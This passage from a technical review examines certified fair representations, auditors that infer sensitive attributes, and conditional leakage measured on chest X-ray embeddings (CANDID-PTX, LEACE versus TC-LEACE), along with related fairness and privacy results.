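$$d_{TV}(P_0,P_1) \le d_{TV}(\hat P_0,\hat P_1) + \epsilon$$

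where the hats mark the distributions of Z calculated from the estimates. Because the encoders are invertible, they neither increase nor reduce the estimation error, so ε depends only on how well the producer has modelled X.

Finding ε is difficult. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that the exact constants are often intractable. Jovanović and colleagues add that estimating a density with high confidence generally requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply the density can change. Without such assumptions, the error can be as large as possible and still be undetectable from the sample. In the earlier population, where each of a trillion cells contains only one group, a model that spreads both groups evenly over all the cells would fit a sample of 100,000 people well. If the encoder left X unchanged, the calculated distance would be 0, while the true distance would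 be 1.

Real data are usually far more regular, and the experimental results are encouraging. The table gives results, as percentages, for the Adult census dataset, where S is sex and Y is whether a person earns more than $50,000. The three rows without a bound are for adversarially trained encoders, including LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues.

| Encoder | Accuracy on Y | Auditor of the type used in training | Different auditor | Calculated limit for any auditor |
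|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99 | 66.68 | 74.50 | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90 | 50.00 | 85.18 | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09 | 72.05 | 84.58 | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43 | not applicable | 59.56 | 61.12 |

The MaxEnt-ARL encoder held its own type of auditor to chance accuracy, but an auditor that preprocessed the representations was right 85% of the time. With Fair Normalizing Flows, a trained auditor came within two percentage points of the calculated limit but did not exceed it. That limit corresponds to a gap of 0.22.

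Balunović and colleagues conclude from tests like this that their density estimates are good enough in practice. An auditor that beat the limit would have proved the limit wrong and exposed a bad estimate. But the auditors were small networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and their failure to beat the limit is the same kind of evidence that a certificate is supposed to replace.

They also made the densities easier to estimate by dropping features, keeping 6 of 128 attributes in a dataset about crime in American communities and 3 in a dataset of law school applicants. On the Heritage Health records, a classifier's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 76.1% before any fairness training. For a producer with X-rays, reducing each image to six numbers would defeat the purpose of releasing embeddings, and estimating the density of whole images accurately enough for a certificate is much harder.

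If the densities can be trusted, though, the method preserves a lot of useful information. On the health records, it reduced the calculated distance between age groups from 0.99 to 0.31. On two tasks that the encoder had not been trained for, accuracy stayed at 73.8% for one and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for the other. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could set rules for density estimation and industrial partners would carry out the estimation. They warn that the effects of poor estimates are "still largely unexplored", particularly for high-dimensional data.

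### An auditor assumed to be optimal

Luo and colleagues make the most direct assumption. Their method, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), lets the producer choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and an error probability, δ. It then either returns an encoder or reports that it found no solution:

1. Divide the labelled people into a selection set and a smaller test set. In the experiments, the test set was 10% of the training data.
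2. Use the selection set to train an encoder that keeps as much information as possible while its estimated gap stays below ε. An auditor trained alongside the encoder supplies the estimate.
3. Freeze the encoder and train an auditor on the selection set to predict S from Z. By the covariance formula given earlier, the best such auditor also finds the largest gap.
4. Run the auditor on the test set and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, release the encoder. Otherwise, return no solution.

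Keeping the test set separate prevents the producer from mistaking overfitting for fairness. Refusing to answer is also sensible, since a small sample may not support the promise the producer wants to make. If an encoder fails, FRG doesn't try another on the same test set, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

Suppose the test set has 2,000 people from each group, and the auditor guesses "1" for 53% of group 1 and 48% of group 0. The measured advantage is then 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the upper end of the interval is about 0.076, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.08. Luo and colleagues calculate the interval with Student's t-test, which is approximate but reasonable for a sample of this size. They found the stricter Hoeffding inequality too conservative.

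### What the confidence interval covers

The optimal auditor's advantage has three parts:

$$Adv(h^*) = \widehat{Adv}(h) + \big[Adv(h) - \widehat{Adv}(h)\big] + \big[Adv(h^*) - Adv(h)\big]$$

The first term is what the producer measures on the test set. The first bracket is sampling error, which the confidence interval limits. The second bracket is the difference between the trained auditor and the optimal one, which nothing in the procedure limits. Luo and colleagues assume this difference is zero and list the assumption among the method's limitations.

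More test data doesn't help. With 200,000 people per group and the same rates of guesses, the interval would shrink to about 0.003 on either side of 0.05. If the optimal auditor's advantage is 0.2, the producer would only be more confident in the wrong limit. In the extreme case, an auditor that gives everyone the same answer has a measured advantage of zero, with no variation. The t-test would put the upper limit at zero, and the encoder would pass for any ε, even if it released the raw data.

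A bad cutoff could easily have the same effect. In the Adult dataset, about a third of people are in the smaller group. Suppose half of all people get a representation that raises their probability of being in that group to 49%, and the rest get one that lowers it to about 17%. With a cutoff of one half, even an auditor that knows these probabilities exactly would have an advantage of zero, although a classifier could have a gap of 0.36.

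### FRG's experiments

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on three datasets. They trained each method 20 times on different random samples and counted how often a downstream classifier's gap exceeded ε on separate test data. The error probability δ was 0.1 throughout.

| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Prediction tasks | Values of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 41,000 | gender | income, gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
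| Heritage Health | 55,000 | gender | illness index, age, gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Californian census | 195,000 | marital status (5 groups) | income, marital status | 0.16 to 0.48 |

FRG stayed within ε in at least 90% of trials on every dataset, including when the classifier's task was to predict S. It also returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Each of the other methods either exceeded ε in at least 10% of trials in some setting or gave less accurate predictions. Four of them, including LAFTR and Gupta and colleagues' method, often stayed within ε on the validation data but exceeded it on the test data. FARE rarely exceeded ε, but classifiers trained on its representations tended to be less accurate.

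These results are good evidence that a separate test set matters, and they suggest that FRG works well against ordinary consumers. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee. Even if a method never failed in 20 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so 20 trials can't confirm a limit of 10%. More importantly, every downstream classifier was a neural network trained with cross-entropy, and a trial counted as a failure only if one of these networks exceeded ε. If the auditor and the classifiers both missed a pattern that another function of Z could have used to exceed ε, the trial counted as a success.

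Very strict limits can also make it hard to find a useful encoder. On the Adult dataset, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, FRG returned no encoder unless the search left an extra margin for passing the test. With enough margin it always returned one, but the AUROC for predicting income was at best 0.59, and it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, with larger margins.

### The case for assuming optimality

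Luo and colleagues defend their assumption on practical grounds. They train the final auditor separately from the encoder, which avoids the instability of adversarial training, and they found ordinary training sufficient in their experiments. They also argue that alternatives such as FARE, whose certificates they found too loose, are worse.

That comparison is slightly unfair to FARE, whose certificates are larger partly because they cover every function of Z. FRG's limits look tighter because they don't account for how far the auditor is from optimal.

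The argument against mutual-information bounds is stronger, because the researchers had tried one. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) presented an earlier version of FRG that assumes nothing about the auditor. This version tests whether the mutual information between Z and S is low enough to rule out a gap above ε. In the later paper, Luo and colleagues report that guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.2 on the Adult dataset required mutual information of at most 0.0044 nats. The encoders that met this limit had gaps close to zero and gave relatively poor predictions of income.

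Part of this looseness is avoidable, since correcting the factor of two described earlier would raise the limit from 0.0044 to about 0.018. The larger problem is that the 2023 version has no way to calculate the mutual information between Z and S, so it limits a quantity at least as large as everything Z reveals about X and S together. An encoder that reveals so little about a person can't be much use for predicting anything. The 2023 version therefore still imposes a limit on the encoder, and an extremely strict one.

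Luo and colleagues also reject the total variation distance as an alternative, mistakenly claiming that no known function connects it to the demographic parity gap. The distance is itself an upper limit on the gap. The obstacle to using it is that nobody can reliably estimate it for an unrestricted encoder.

A producer could keep FRG's separate test set and its option to return no solution, and add a proven limit on the auditor's shortfall. FRG's encoder already adds random noise to Z, so the producer could get this limit by fixing the noise level, limiting the length of the encoder's output and using the plug-in auditor of Gitiaux and Rangwala, but the certificate would then depend on limits on the encoder again.

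| Route | What the producer must assume | Type of bound | Can the producer check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth optimal auditor (Diaz and colleagues) | The Barron constant is below a known value, and training reached the lowest possible error | Lower bound on every auditor's squared error, with a chosen confidence | Generally not. The constant depends on the unknown optimal auditor, and more training can show that an earlier run missed the minimum but not that the latest one reached it |
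| Known densities (Balunović and colleagues) | The estimated densities of X are within a known distance of the true ones | Upper bound on every classifier's gap, with a chosen confidence | Only with further assumptions about the densities or a trusted source for them. An auditor that beats the bound can expose a bad estimate |
| Optimal auditor (Luo and colleagues) | The trained auditor's advantage equals that of the best function of Z | Upper bound on every classifier's gap, with a chosen confidence; without the assumption, a bound on one auditor's advantage | No. A better auditor would disprove it, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it |

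## What if the permitted task itself reveals the attribute?

Under the certificates so far, any ability to predict S from Z counts as leakage. That standard is awkward when a producer releases Z for a task whose label is evidence of S. The hospital in the first example shares embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A recipient who detects a pneumothorax, as the hospital intends, also learns that the patient is much more likely to have a tube.

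He and colleagues measured this on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Experts had outlined the pneumothoraces and tubes in the images.

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 |

Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax (b₁ = 0.88), compared with 11% of the images without a tube (b₀ = 0.11). The difference, β = b₁ − b₀, is 0.77.

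An auditor that sees only the diagnosis, not the embeddings, and answers "tube" for every pneumothorax therefore has an advantage of 0.77 and a balanced accuracy of 0.886. Its AUROC is also 0.886, because AUROC equals balanced accuracy for a score with only two values.

He and colleagues call this kind of inference imputation, and its best possible AUROC, ½ + |β|/2, the imputation ceiling. Conditional leakage is what Z adds to that ceiling.

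### Is attribute inference more than imputation?

The distinction comes from work on a different target. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) examines attackers who know most of a person's record, have access to a model trained on that record, and want to infer the one missing attribute. Earlier studies had reported successful attacks of this kind. Jayaraman and Evans tested how well the same attacker would do without the model by training a separate neural network to predict the missing attribute from the others.

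In one experiment, the model predicted surgical procedures from Texas hospital records. The attacker tried to pick out Hispanic patients from 10,000 training records, about 28% of which belonged to Hispanic patients. The table shows the share of the attacker's 100 most confident picks that were right. Both attacks on the model also used the imputation result.

| Method | 5,000 other records | 500 other records | 50 other records |
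|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| With the model's outputs | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| With the model's internal neurons | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Access to the model made almost no difference when the attacker had 5,000 records from the same population. When the attacker had only a few records, the attack on the neurons did much better than imputation, because the model had learned things about the population that the attacker didn't know. So the older attacks are mostly just imputation, but an attacker with little data can do better than imputation by looking inside the model.

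The averages also hide how much the neurons reveal about some patients. Even with 5,000 records, the neurons strongly indicated that about 76 patients were Hispanic, although imputation had rated them unlikely to be. About half of these patients were Hispanic.

Imputation here uses everything else in the record, whereas the ceiling of 0.886 uses only the diagnosis, so a recipient who also knows a patient's age or ward might guess better. The baseline also depends on the quality of the attacker's data. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes practical imputation, which relies on auxiliary data, from an ideal version. When the auxiliary data differed from the target population, practical imputation did poorly in the most vulnerable groups and attacks on the model did better.

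In *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct hidden columns from synthetic tables, the baseline and the attack are nearly the same, because a standard tool for filling in missing values is essentially one of the attacks. *DeSIA* (2025) avoids the problem by randomizing the sensitive attribute, so that nothing else in the record can predict it. A hospital can't randomly add or remove chest tubes in its X-rays, so it has to measure the baseline instead.

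### Above and below the ceiling

Suppose that Z has no conditional leakage. Among people with the same label, its distribution is then the same whatever their S. Write Q₀ and Q₁ for the distributions of Z among people with Y = 0 and Y = 1. Each group's distribution is a mixture of these two:

$$P_s(z) = (1-b_s)\,Q_0(z) + b_s\,Q_1(z)$$

Subtracting one group from the other gives

$$P_1(z) - P_0(z) = \beta\,\big(Q_1(z) - Q_0(z)\big)$$

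so the total variation distance between the groups is |β| times the distance between the labels, and can't exceed |β|. For the X-rays, no auditor of such a Z could have an advantage above 0.77. He and colleagues prove the matching limit for AUROC, including for auditors that see Y as well as Z. A score above 0.886, by more than sampling error, is therefore proof of conditional leakage.

A score below the ceiling does not prove that the released data hides the attribute. Suppose the hospital released a single bit Z for each image, equal to 1 if the image shows a tube or a pneumothorax but not both. The bit is 1 for 11.9% of images with a tube and 10.9% of images without one, so the best auditor who sees only Z has a balanced accuracy of 0.505. But anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out every patient's tube status. The bit is also useful for the task, because it flags all 1,943 untreated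 pneumothoraces with only 170 false alarms, although it misses all 1,253 treated ones.

A common audit compares what an attack recovers from the representation with what the label alone reveals. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim et al., 2026), for example, uses such a "label-only leakage floor" for representations sent over noisy channels. He et al. object that this comparison can expose leakage beyond the label but can't rule it out.

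### The conditional AUROC

To measure conditional leakage directly, one can compare only people who have the same label. With AUROC_y for the auditor's AUROC among people with label y, the conditional AUROC is the weighted average

$$AUROC_{cond} = \sum_{y} v_y\, AUROC_y, \qquad v_y = \frac{n_{y1}\,n_{y0}}{n_{01}\,n_{00} + n_{11}\,n_{10}}$$

where n_ys is the number of test people with label y and attribute s, so each label counts in proportion to the pairs it supplies. The auditor sees Y as well as Z, whether or not the producer releases Y.

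Imputation scores exactly 0.5 by this measure, because knowing the diagnosis doesn't help rank two patients who share it. The one-bit release scores 1. The ordinary AUROC mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. In the X-ray data, only 20% of its pairs have the same diagnosis.

A conditional AUROC of 0.5 doesn't establish that there is no conditional leakage. The auditor may have been too weak, or a score above chance for one label may have cancelled a score below chance for the other, so an audit should also report the two scores separately. In this dataset, images without a pneumothorax get 53% of the weight in the conditional AUROC, although only 170 of them show a tube.

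### An impossible combination

If Y and S are binary and associated, so that β is not zero, no representation can be independent of S, have no conditional leakage and still be useful for the task.

Without conditional leakage, P₁(z) − P₀(z) equals β(Q₁(z) − Q₀(z)) for every z, as shown above. If Z is also independent of S, the left side is zero everywhere, and since β is not zero, Q₁ must equal Q₀. Z then has the same distribution for both labels, so it carries no information about Y.

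He and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version that covers any score computed from Z. If Z is independent of S, every task score that carries information about Y must itself have conditional leakage. Fairness researchers know this as the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

The equation also gives the size of the conflict. Suppose a representation of the X-rays has no conditional leakage and supports a pneumothorax detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.9, which is an advantage of 0.8. Then some auditor must have an advantage of at least 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.62, in predicting the tube. A certificate below 0.62 would be evidence that the claim of no conditional leakage, or the certificate, is wrong.

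The result can fail with three labels. Suppose a condition is absent, mild or severe, with shares of 25%, 50% and 25% in group 0 and 40%, 20% and 40% in group 1. The released bit is 0 if the condition is absent, 1 if it is severe, and set by a fair coin toss if it is mild. This bit is 1 for half of each group and reveals nothing about S among people with the same label, but it is still informative about the condition.

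### Erasing within each diagnosis

The same conflict affects linear erasure. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean representations for the two labels. If the mean within each label doesn't depend on S, then

$$E[Z \mid S=1] - E[Z \mid S=0] = \beta\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

LEACE, the linear eraser described earlier, makes the left side zero. Then either the labels have equal means, which removes the linear task signal, or the two groups still have different means within at least one label.

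Suppose that a pneumothorax raises a linear detector's score by d on average, with or without a tube. This adds 0.88d to the average score of patients with tubes and 0.11d to that of patients without them. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so something else must lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77d. A treated pneumothorax then scores only 0.23d above an image with neither condition, and the detector often misses it, much as the one-bit release did.

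He and colleagues therefore change what the eraser removes. With q for the share of people with Y = 1, r_y for the share of people with label y who have S = 1, and c_y for the covariance between Z and S within that label,

$$Cov(Z,S) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The first two terms are linear conditional leakage, and the last comes from imputation. LEACE sets only their sum to zero, so nonzero terms can cancel. Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) sets c₀ and c₁ to zero separately and leaves the last term alone. It follows the same steps as LEACE but removes the directions that correspond to c₀ and c₁ (at most two) instead of the single direction correlated with S.

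The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser but neither to apply it to new patients. After erasure, the two groups have equal means within each diagnosis on the fitting data. Their overall means still differ, by design, so TC-LEACE would fail an audit for global linear guardedness. Like LEACE, it gives no protection against nonlinear auditors.

### Results on the X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays from other sources. They split the data by patient, then fit the erasers and trained the auditors on separate groups of patients. For each auditor, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network and kept whichever did better on validation data.

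| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from Z alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural detector | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The original embeddings score above the ceiling of 0.886, which already shows conditional leakage. After LEACE, they would pass two common audits. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, by construction, and the auditor of Z alone scores 0.804, below the ceiling. But the conditional AUROC is 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), so a recipient who knows the diagnosis can still learn a good deal about who has had a tube. When He and colleagues shuffled the auditor's training labels for the tube within each diagnosis, the conditional AUROC reached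 only about 0.58 by chance.

An audit of Z alone would also rank the erasers wrongly for this purpose. TC-LEACE scores worse in that audit, 0.857 against 0.804, although the two erasers' conditional leakage is practically the same. TC-LEACE keeps the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway, so the linear detector loses 0.042 of its AUROC instead of 0.176.

Most of LEACE's loss in performance occurred where the argument about means predicts. The linear detector's AUROC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614 with LEACE, but only to 0.887 with TC-LEACE. Its AUROC for untreated pneumothoraces also fell, from 0.886 to 0.808 with LEACE and 0.854 with TC-LEACE. The drop for treated patients may matter less, since someone has already found their pneumothorax and the original detector may have partly used the tube as a shortcut.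 The neural detector lost little with either eraser, so the choice of eraser matters mainly to consumers who use linear models.

TC-LEACE was designed to remove conditional leakage but did not reduce it below LEACE's level. This was partly because the auditor was often nonlinear and partly because the eraser had only about 100 images with a tube and no pneumothorax from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released, logistic regressions given the diagnosis scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural auditor's conditional AUROC was still 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

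Results were similar for two other encoders. After LEACE, the neural auditor's conditional AUROC was 0.723 for DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary images, and 0.731 for BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text.

A third defence, post-hoc orthogonalization, made the attribute easier to recover. It estimates how the embedding changes with S and subtracts that change from the embedding of every patient who has the attribute. The neural auditor's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. This is probably because much of the average difference between patients with and without tubes is due to pneumothorax. Subtracting all of it shifts the embeddings of patients with tubes too far, and among patients with the same diagnosis, that shift reveals who has a tube.

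All of these results come from one pair of labels at one hospital. He and colleagues fixed their hypotheses before the main experiment, but they had already used the same X-rays in exploratory runs.

### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

To see how the effects depend on β, He and colleagues used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute as Y and the other as S, and kept the 85 pairs with enough images for every combination of the two attributes' values. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684, and was highest with smiling as Y and high cheekbones as S. They tested four general-purpose encoders and kept 80% of the celebrities out of all exploratory work.

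After LEACE, linear auditors of Z alone had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new people, depending on the encoder, while neural auditors averaged 0.863 to 0.903. The conditional AUROC was 0.860 to 0.900, and LEACE left at least 91% of the original conditional leakage. For these attributes, the gap between linear and nonlinear auditors matters far more than the choice between ordinary and conditional audits. The ordinary AUROC was about 0.003 higher than the conditional one on average, and 0.008 to 0.010 higher in the third of pairs with the strongest association.

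The benefit of TC-LEACE was also concentrated in that third, where it removed about two thirds of the linear detector's loss on pairs of people with different values of S. Where the association was weakest, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of planned tests.

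A producer can estimate the loss LEACE will cause before erasing anything, using a formula derived by He and colleagues. The formula takes β and the linear detector's AUROC within each group, and assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal variances. Its prediction of the loss on pairs with different S was off by about 0.003 on average. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

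### The price of equal rates

Removing the permitted association is costly for any method, not only linear ones. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on the errors of every classifier that satisfies demographic parity. With err₀ and err₁ for the shares of the two groups that the classifier g gets wrong,

$$err_0(g) + err_1(g) \ge |\beta| - \Delta(g) \ge |\beta| - d_{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

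The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If a classifier gives positive decisions to a share a of a group in which a share b has Y = 1, its error rate on that group is at least |a − b|. The two groups' values of b differ by |β|. If their values of a are equal, the two error rates must therefore sum to at least |β|. If their values of a differ, the sum must be at least |β| minus that difference.

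For the X-rays, a detector with no demographic parity gap must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 0.77, so it is wrong about at least 39% of one group. Overall accuracy can hide this. A detector could be perfect for patients without tubes and flag only 11% of patients with tubes. It would flag both groups at the same rate and be 94% accurate overall, but it would miss most of the treated pneumothoraces.

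The second inequality means that a fairness certificate also implies a minimum error. If a producer certifies that no classifier's gap exceeds 0.2, then every pneumothorax detector trained on that representation has group errors that add up to at least 0.57.

The bound is often loose. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned over $50,000, a difference of 0.197. Training against an auditor reduced the income classifier's gap from 0.189 to 0.032, while the sum of the two error rates rose only from 0.275 to 0.295. Giving the auditor ten times more weight reduced the gap only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360.

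These errors are measured against the recorded Y. If the records are biased, disagreeing with them is not necessarily a drawback. If the records are correct, a producer can choose a fairness criterion that a perfect classifier satisfies, such as equalized odds or accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. Zhao, Coston and colleagues discuss accuracy parity as an alternative in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019).

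### Some attribute always leaks, but not every attribute

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) showed that a useful representation generally cannot reveal only the task label. Some researchers have hoped for such a representation. Ruling out conditional leakage of one chosen attribute is a much more modest goal.

They call what Y alone reveals about an attribute fundamental leakage, and measure it by the success rate of the best guess. A representation Z satisfies their least-privilege principle with factor F if, for every attribute S, an attacker who sees both Z and Y succeeds at most F times as often as one who sees only Y. S can be any function of the data and the label, including a randomized one.

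Their theorem assumes that every label is possible for every input, as when labels are noisy or subjective. If Z raises the best accuracy on Y by more than a factor of F over guessing, then Z violates the principle with factor F. Every useful representation therefore reveals more about *some* attribute than the label does. The theorem does not imply that this holds for every attribute, or for the one a producer cares about.

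The leaking attribute can be an artificial one that hardly anyone would want to protect. Suppose a person's data consists of two independent coin tosses, A and B, and Y agrees with A 90% of the time. The encoder releases A, which raises accuracy on Y from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, and reveals nothing about B, even to someone who knows Y. Now suppose each person also has a ticket, numbered 10 if Y differs from A and otherwise given a random number from 1 to 9. Someone who knows only Y guesses the ticket correctly 10% of the time. Someone who also knows A can tell whether the two agree, and is right 20% of the time. The ticket therefore leaks by a factor of 2, as the theorem requires.

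The assumption about labels also matters. If Y is a fixed function of X, the encoder can compute Y and release only Y, which reveals nothing beyond the label.

Stadler and colleagues' experiments used more ordinary attributes. On photographs of faces with 12 labelled attributes, they trained a network to predict each attribute in turn, then tried to infer the others from its last layer. For every task, the representation improved guesses of at least one other attribute, beyond what the task label revealed, by more than it improved guesses of the label. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, its leakage fell, but another attribute still leaked more than the task gained. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. It is good evidence against a promise to reveal "nothing else", but not against a promise about a single named attribute.

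Their measure can also miss imputation of an uncommon attribute because it is based on success rates. Only 39% of the patients with a pneumothorax have a tube, so "no tube" remains the best guess for every patient.

### Which audit to run

A marginal audit, which tests Z alone against chance, suits a producer who wants recipients to learn nothing about S from Z by any route. Such a producer may have promised demographic parity, or may not know the consumers' tasks in advance and so have no Y to condition on. The audit also suits cases where people would object to having S inferred at all. In Stadler and colleagues' face data, the label "attractive" was correlated with recorded gender, and someone who agrees to be rated for attractiveness may not expect the rating to reveal their gender. But if Y is released along with Z, auditing Z alone is not enough even for this producer, as the one-bit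 release shows.

A conditional audit is right when the recipient is entitled to learn Y and the producer accepts whatever the recipient can infer from it. The audit should then measure what the embedding reveals about S beyond what Y does. An audit of Z alone can count permitted inference as leakage, or miss leakage among people with the same diagnosis. The conditional audit is also the natural choice for equalized odds. It needs enough people in every combination of Y and S, and even a dataset of 19,237 X-rays barely had enough.

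An audit that conditions on Y does not count what Y reveals as leakage, so the choice of Y needs its own justification. If the hospital described the task as detecting *treated* pneumothorax, the ceiling would rise to about 0.94, and a conditional audit could pass a release that exposed nearly nine in ten of the patients with tubes. The exemption also applies only to a recipient who has that task. CANDID-PTX records rib fractures too, and a group that receives the same embeddings to study fractures has no permission to learn who has a pneumothorax. For that group, a tube inferred from the pneumothorax is leakage.

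## If an auditor finds the attribute, is the system unfair?

If an auditor can predict S well from Z, we know only that Z contains information about S. Calling a deployed system unfair also requires showing that its classifier g uses this information and that this use is unfair. The classifier uses the information if changing the part of Z that carries it, and nothing else, would change its decisions.

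A representation can contain information that a classifier doesn't use. Suppose Z contains two independent numbers, one measuring the fluid around a person's lungs and the other equal to S, and g flags everyone whose first number is above a cutoff. An auditor that reads the second number has an advantage of 1, but changing that number would change none of g's decisions, and g flags both groups at the same rate. The audit is a valid warning that another consumer of Z could build a classifier with a gap of 1, but it is not evidence about g.

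In Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray experiments, a linear auditor predicted sex from RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. Yet classifiers trained on those embeddings called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate.

Using S can also be fair. Suppose that in group 0, a blood marker is at level 1 in healthy people and 3 in ill people, while in group 1 it is at 3 in healthy people and 5 in ill people. The illness is equally common in both groups. A classifier that uses only the marker must treat everyone at level 3 alike, so it either flags every healthy person in group 1 or misses every ill person in group 0. A classifier that also uses S makes no mistakes and flags both groups at the same rate. An encoder could instead hide S completely and keep the diagnosis by subtracting 2 from the marker level of everyone in group 1, but it would be using S to do so.

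Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, give the example of breast cancer, for which sex is a direct causal factor. They suggest that a model's reliance on such an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect.

### From encoding to use in chest X-rays

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021; often cited as Gichoya et al., 2022, after the journal version) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. In identifying Black patients, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two. Radiologists can't do this. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear predictor on a newer encoder's features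 also did better than three radiologists at predicting sex, age and race from 480 X-rays.

Banerjee and colleagues found no simple explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the networks' AUROC for Black patients at 0.94 or higher.

They then took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. From this they inferred that disease models probably learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The experiment doesn't support the inference that the models use these cues, because a network can encode information without using it to detect disease.

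Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed why in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They repeated the test with networks that could not have learned about race from diagnosing patients. The table gives the AUROC for each group on CheXpert, one of the same collections.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
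| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, but its features predicted race as well as the disease model's features did. So the disease model's score on predicting race is not evidence that it learned race by learning to detect disease.

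Glocker and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate the problem. A model may use the same features to classify both colour and shape, with different weights for each task, even though shape is irrelevant to colour. Retraining the last layer can't distinguish this harmless case from one where the two tasks depend on each other. They therefore call a positive result necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the attribute. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because the new last layer is a linear auditor and can miss information that a classifier uses, as in the disc and ring example.

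They also tested more directly whether the model used race. A network trained on disease, race and sex together detected disease about as well as one trained on disease alone, which suggests that race added little. They then set one cutoff for all patients, chosen so that 20% of people with a finding would be wrongly labeled "no finding". The rate for Black patients was 3 percentage points higher on CheXpert and 5 points higher on a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. Most of this difference disappeared when they resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease prevalence. Differences remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the model was worse at detecting in Black patients on CheXpert.

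Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, though they warned that their methods could miss weak associations. Resampling helps explain a disparity, but it does not change which patients a hospital treats, so a disparity due to age still affects them.

### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the attribute, the training method and its settings. They froze each model's features, measured how well a linear auditor predicted the attribute from them, and compared that with the difference between groups in how often the model missed disease. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

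The researchers conclude that encoding the attribute leads to unfairness. A correlation across models doesn't establish this, because something else, such as how strongly training discourages complicated patterns, could affect both the encoding and the fairness gaps. Their better evidence is that training against an auditor could close the gaps at the original hospital while keeping the overall AUROC similar.

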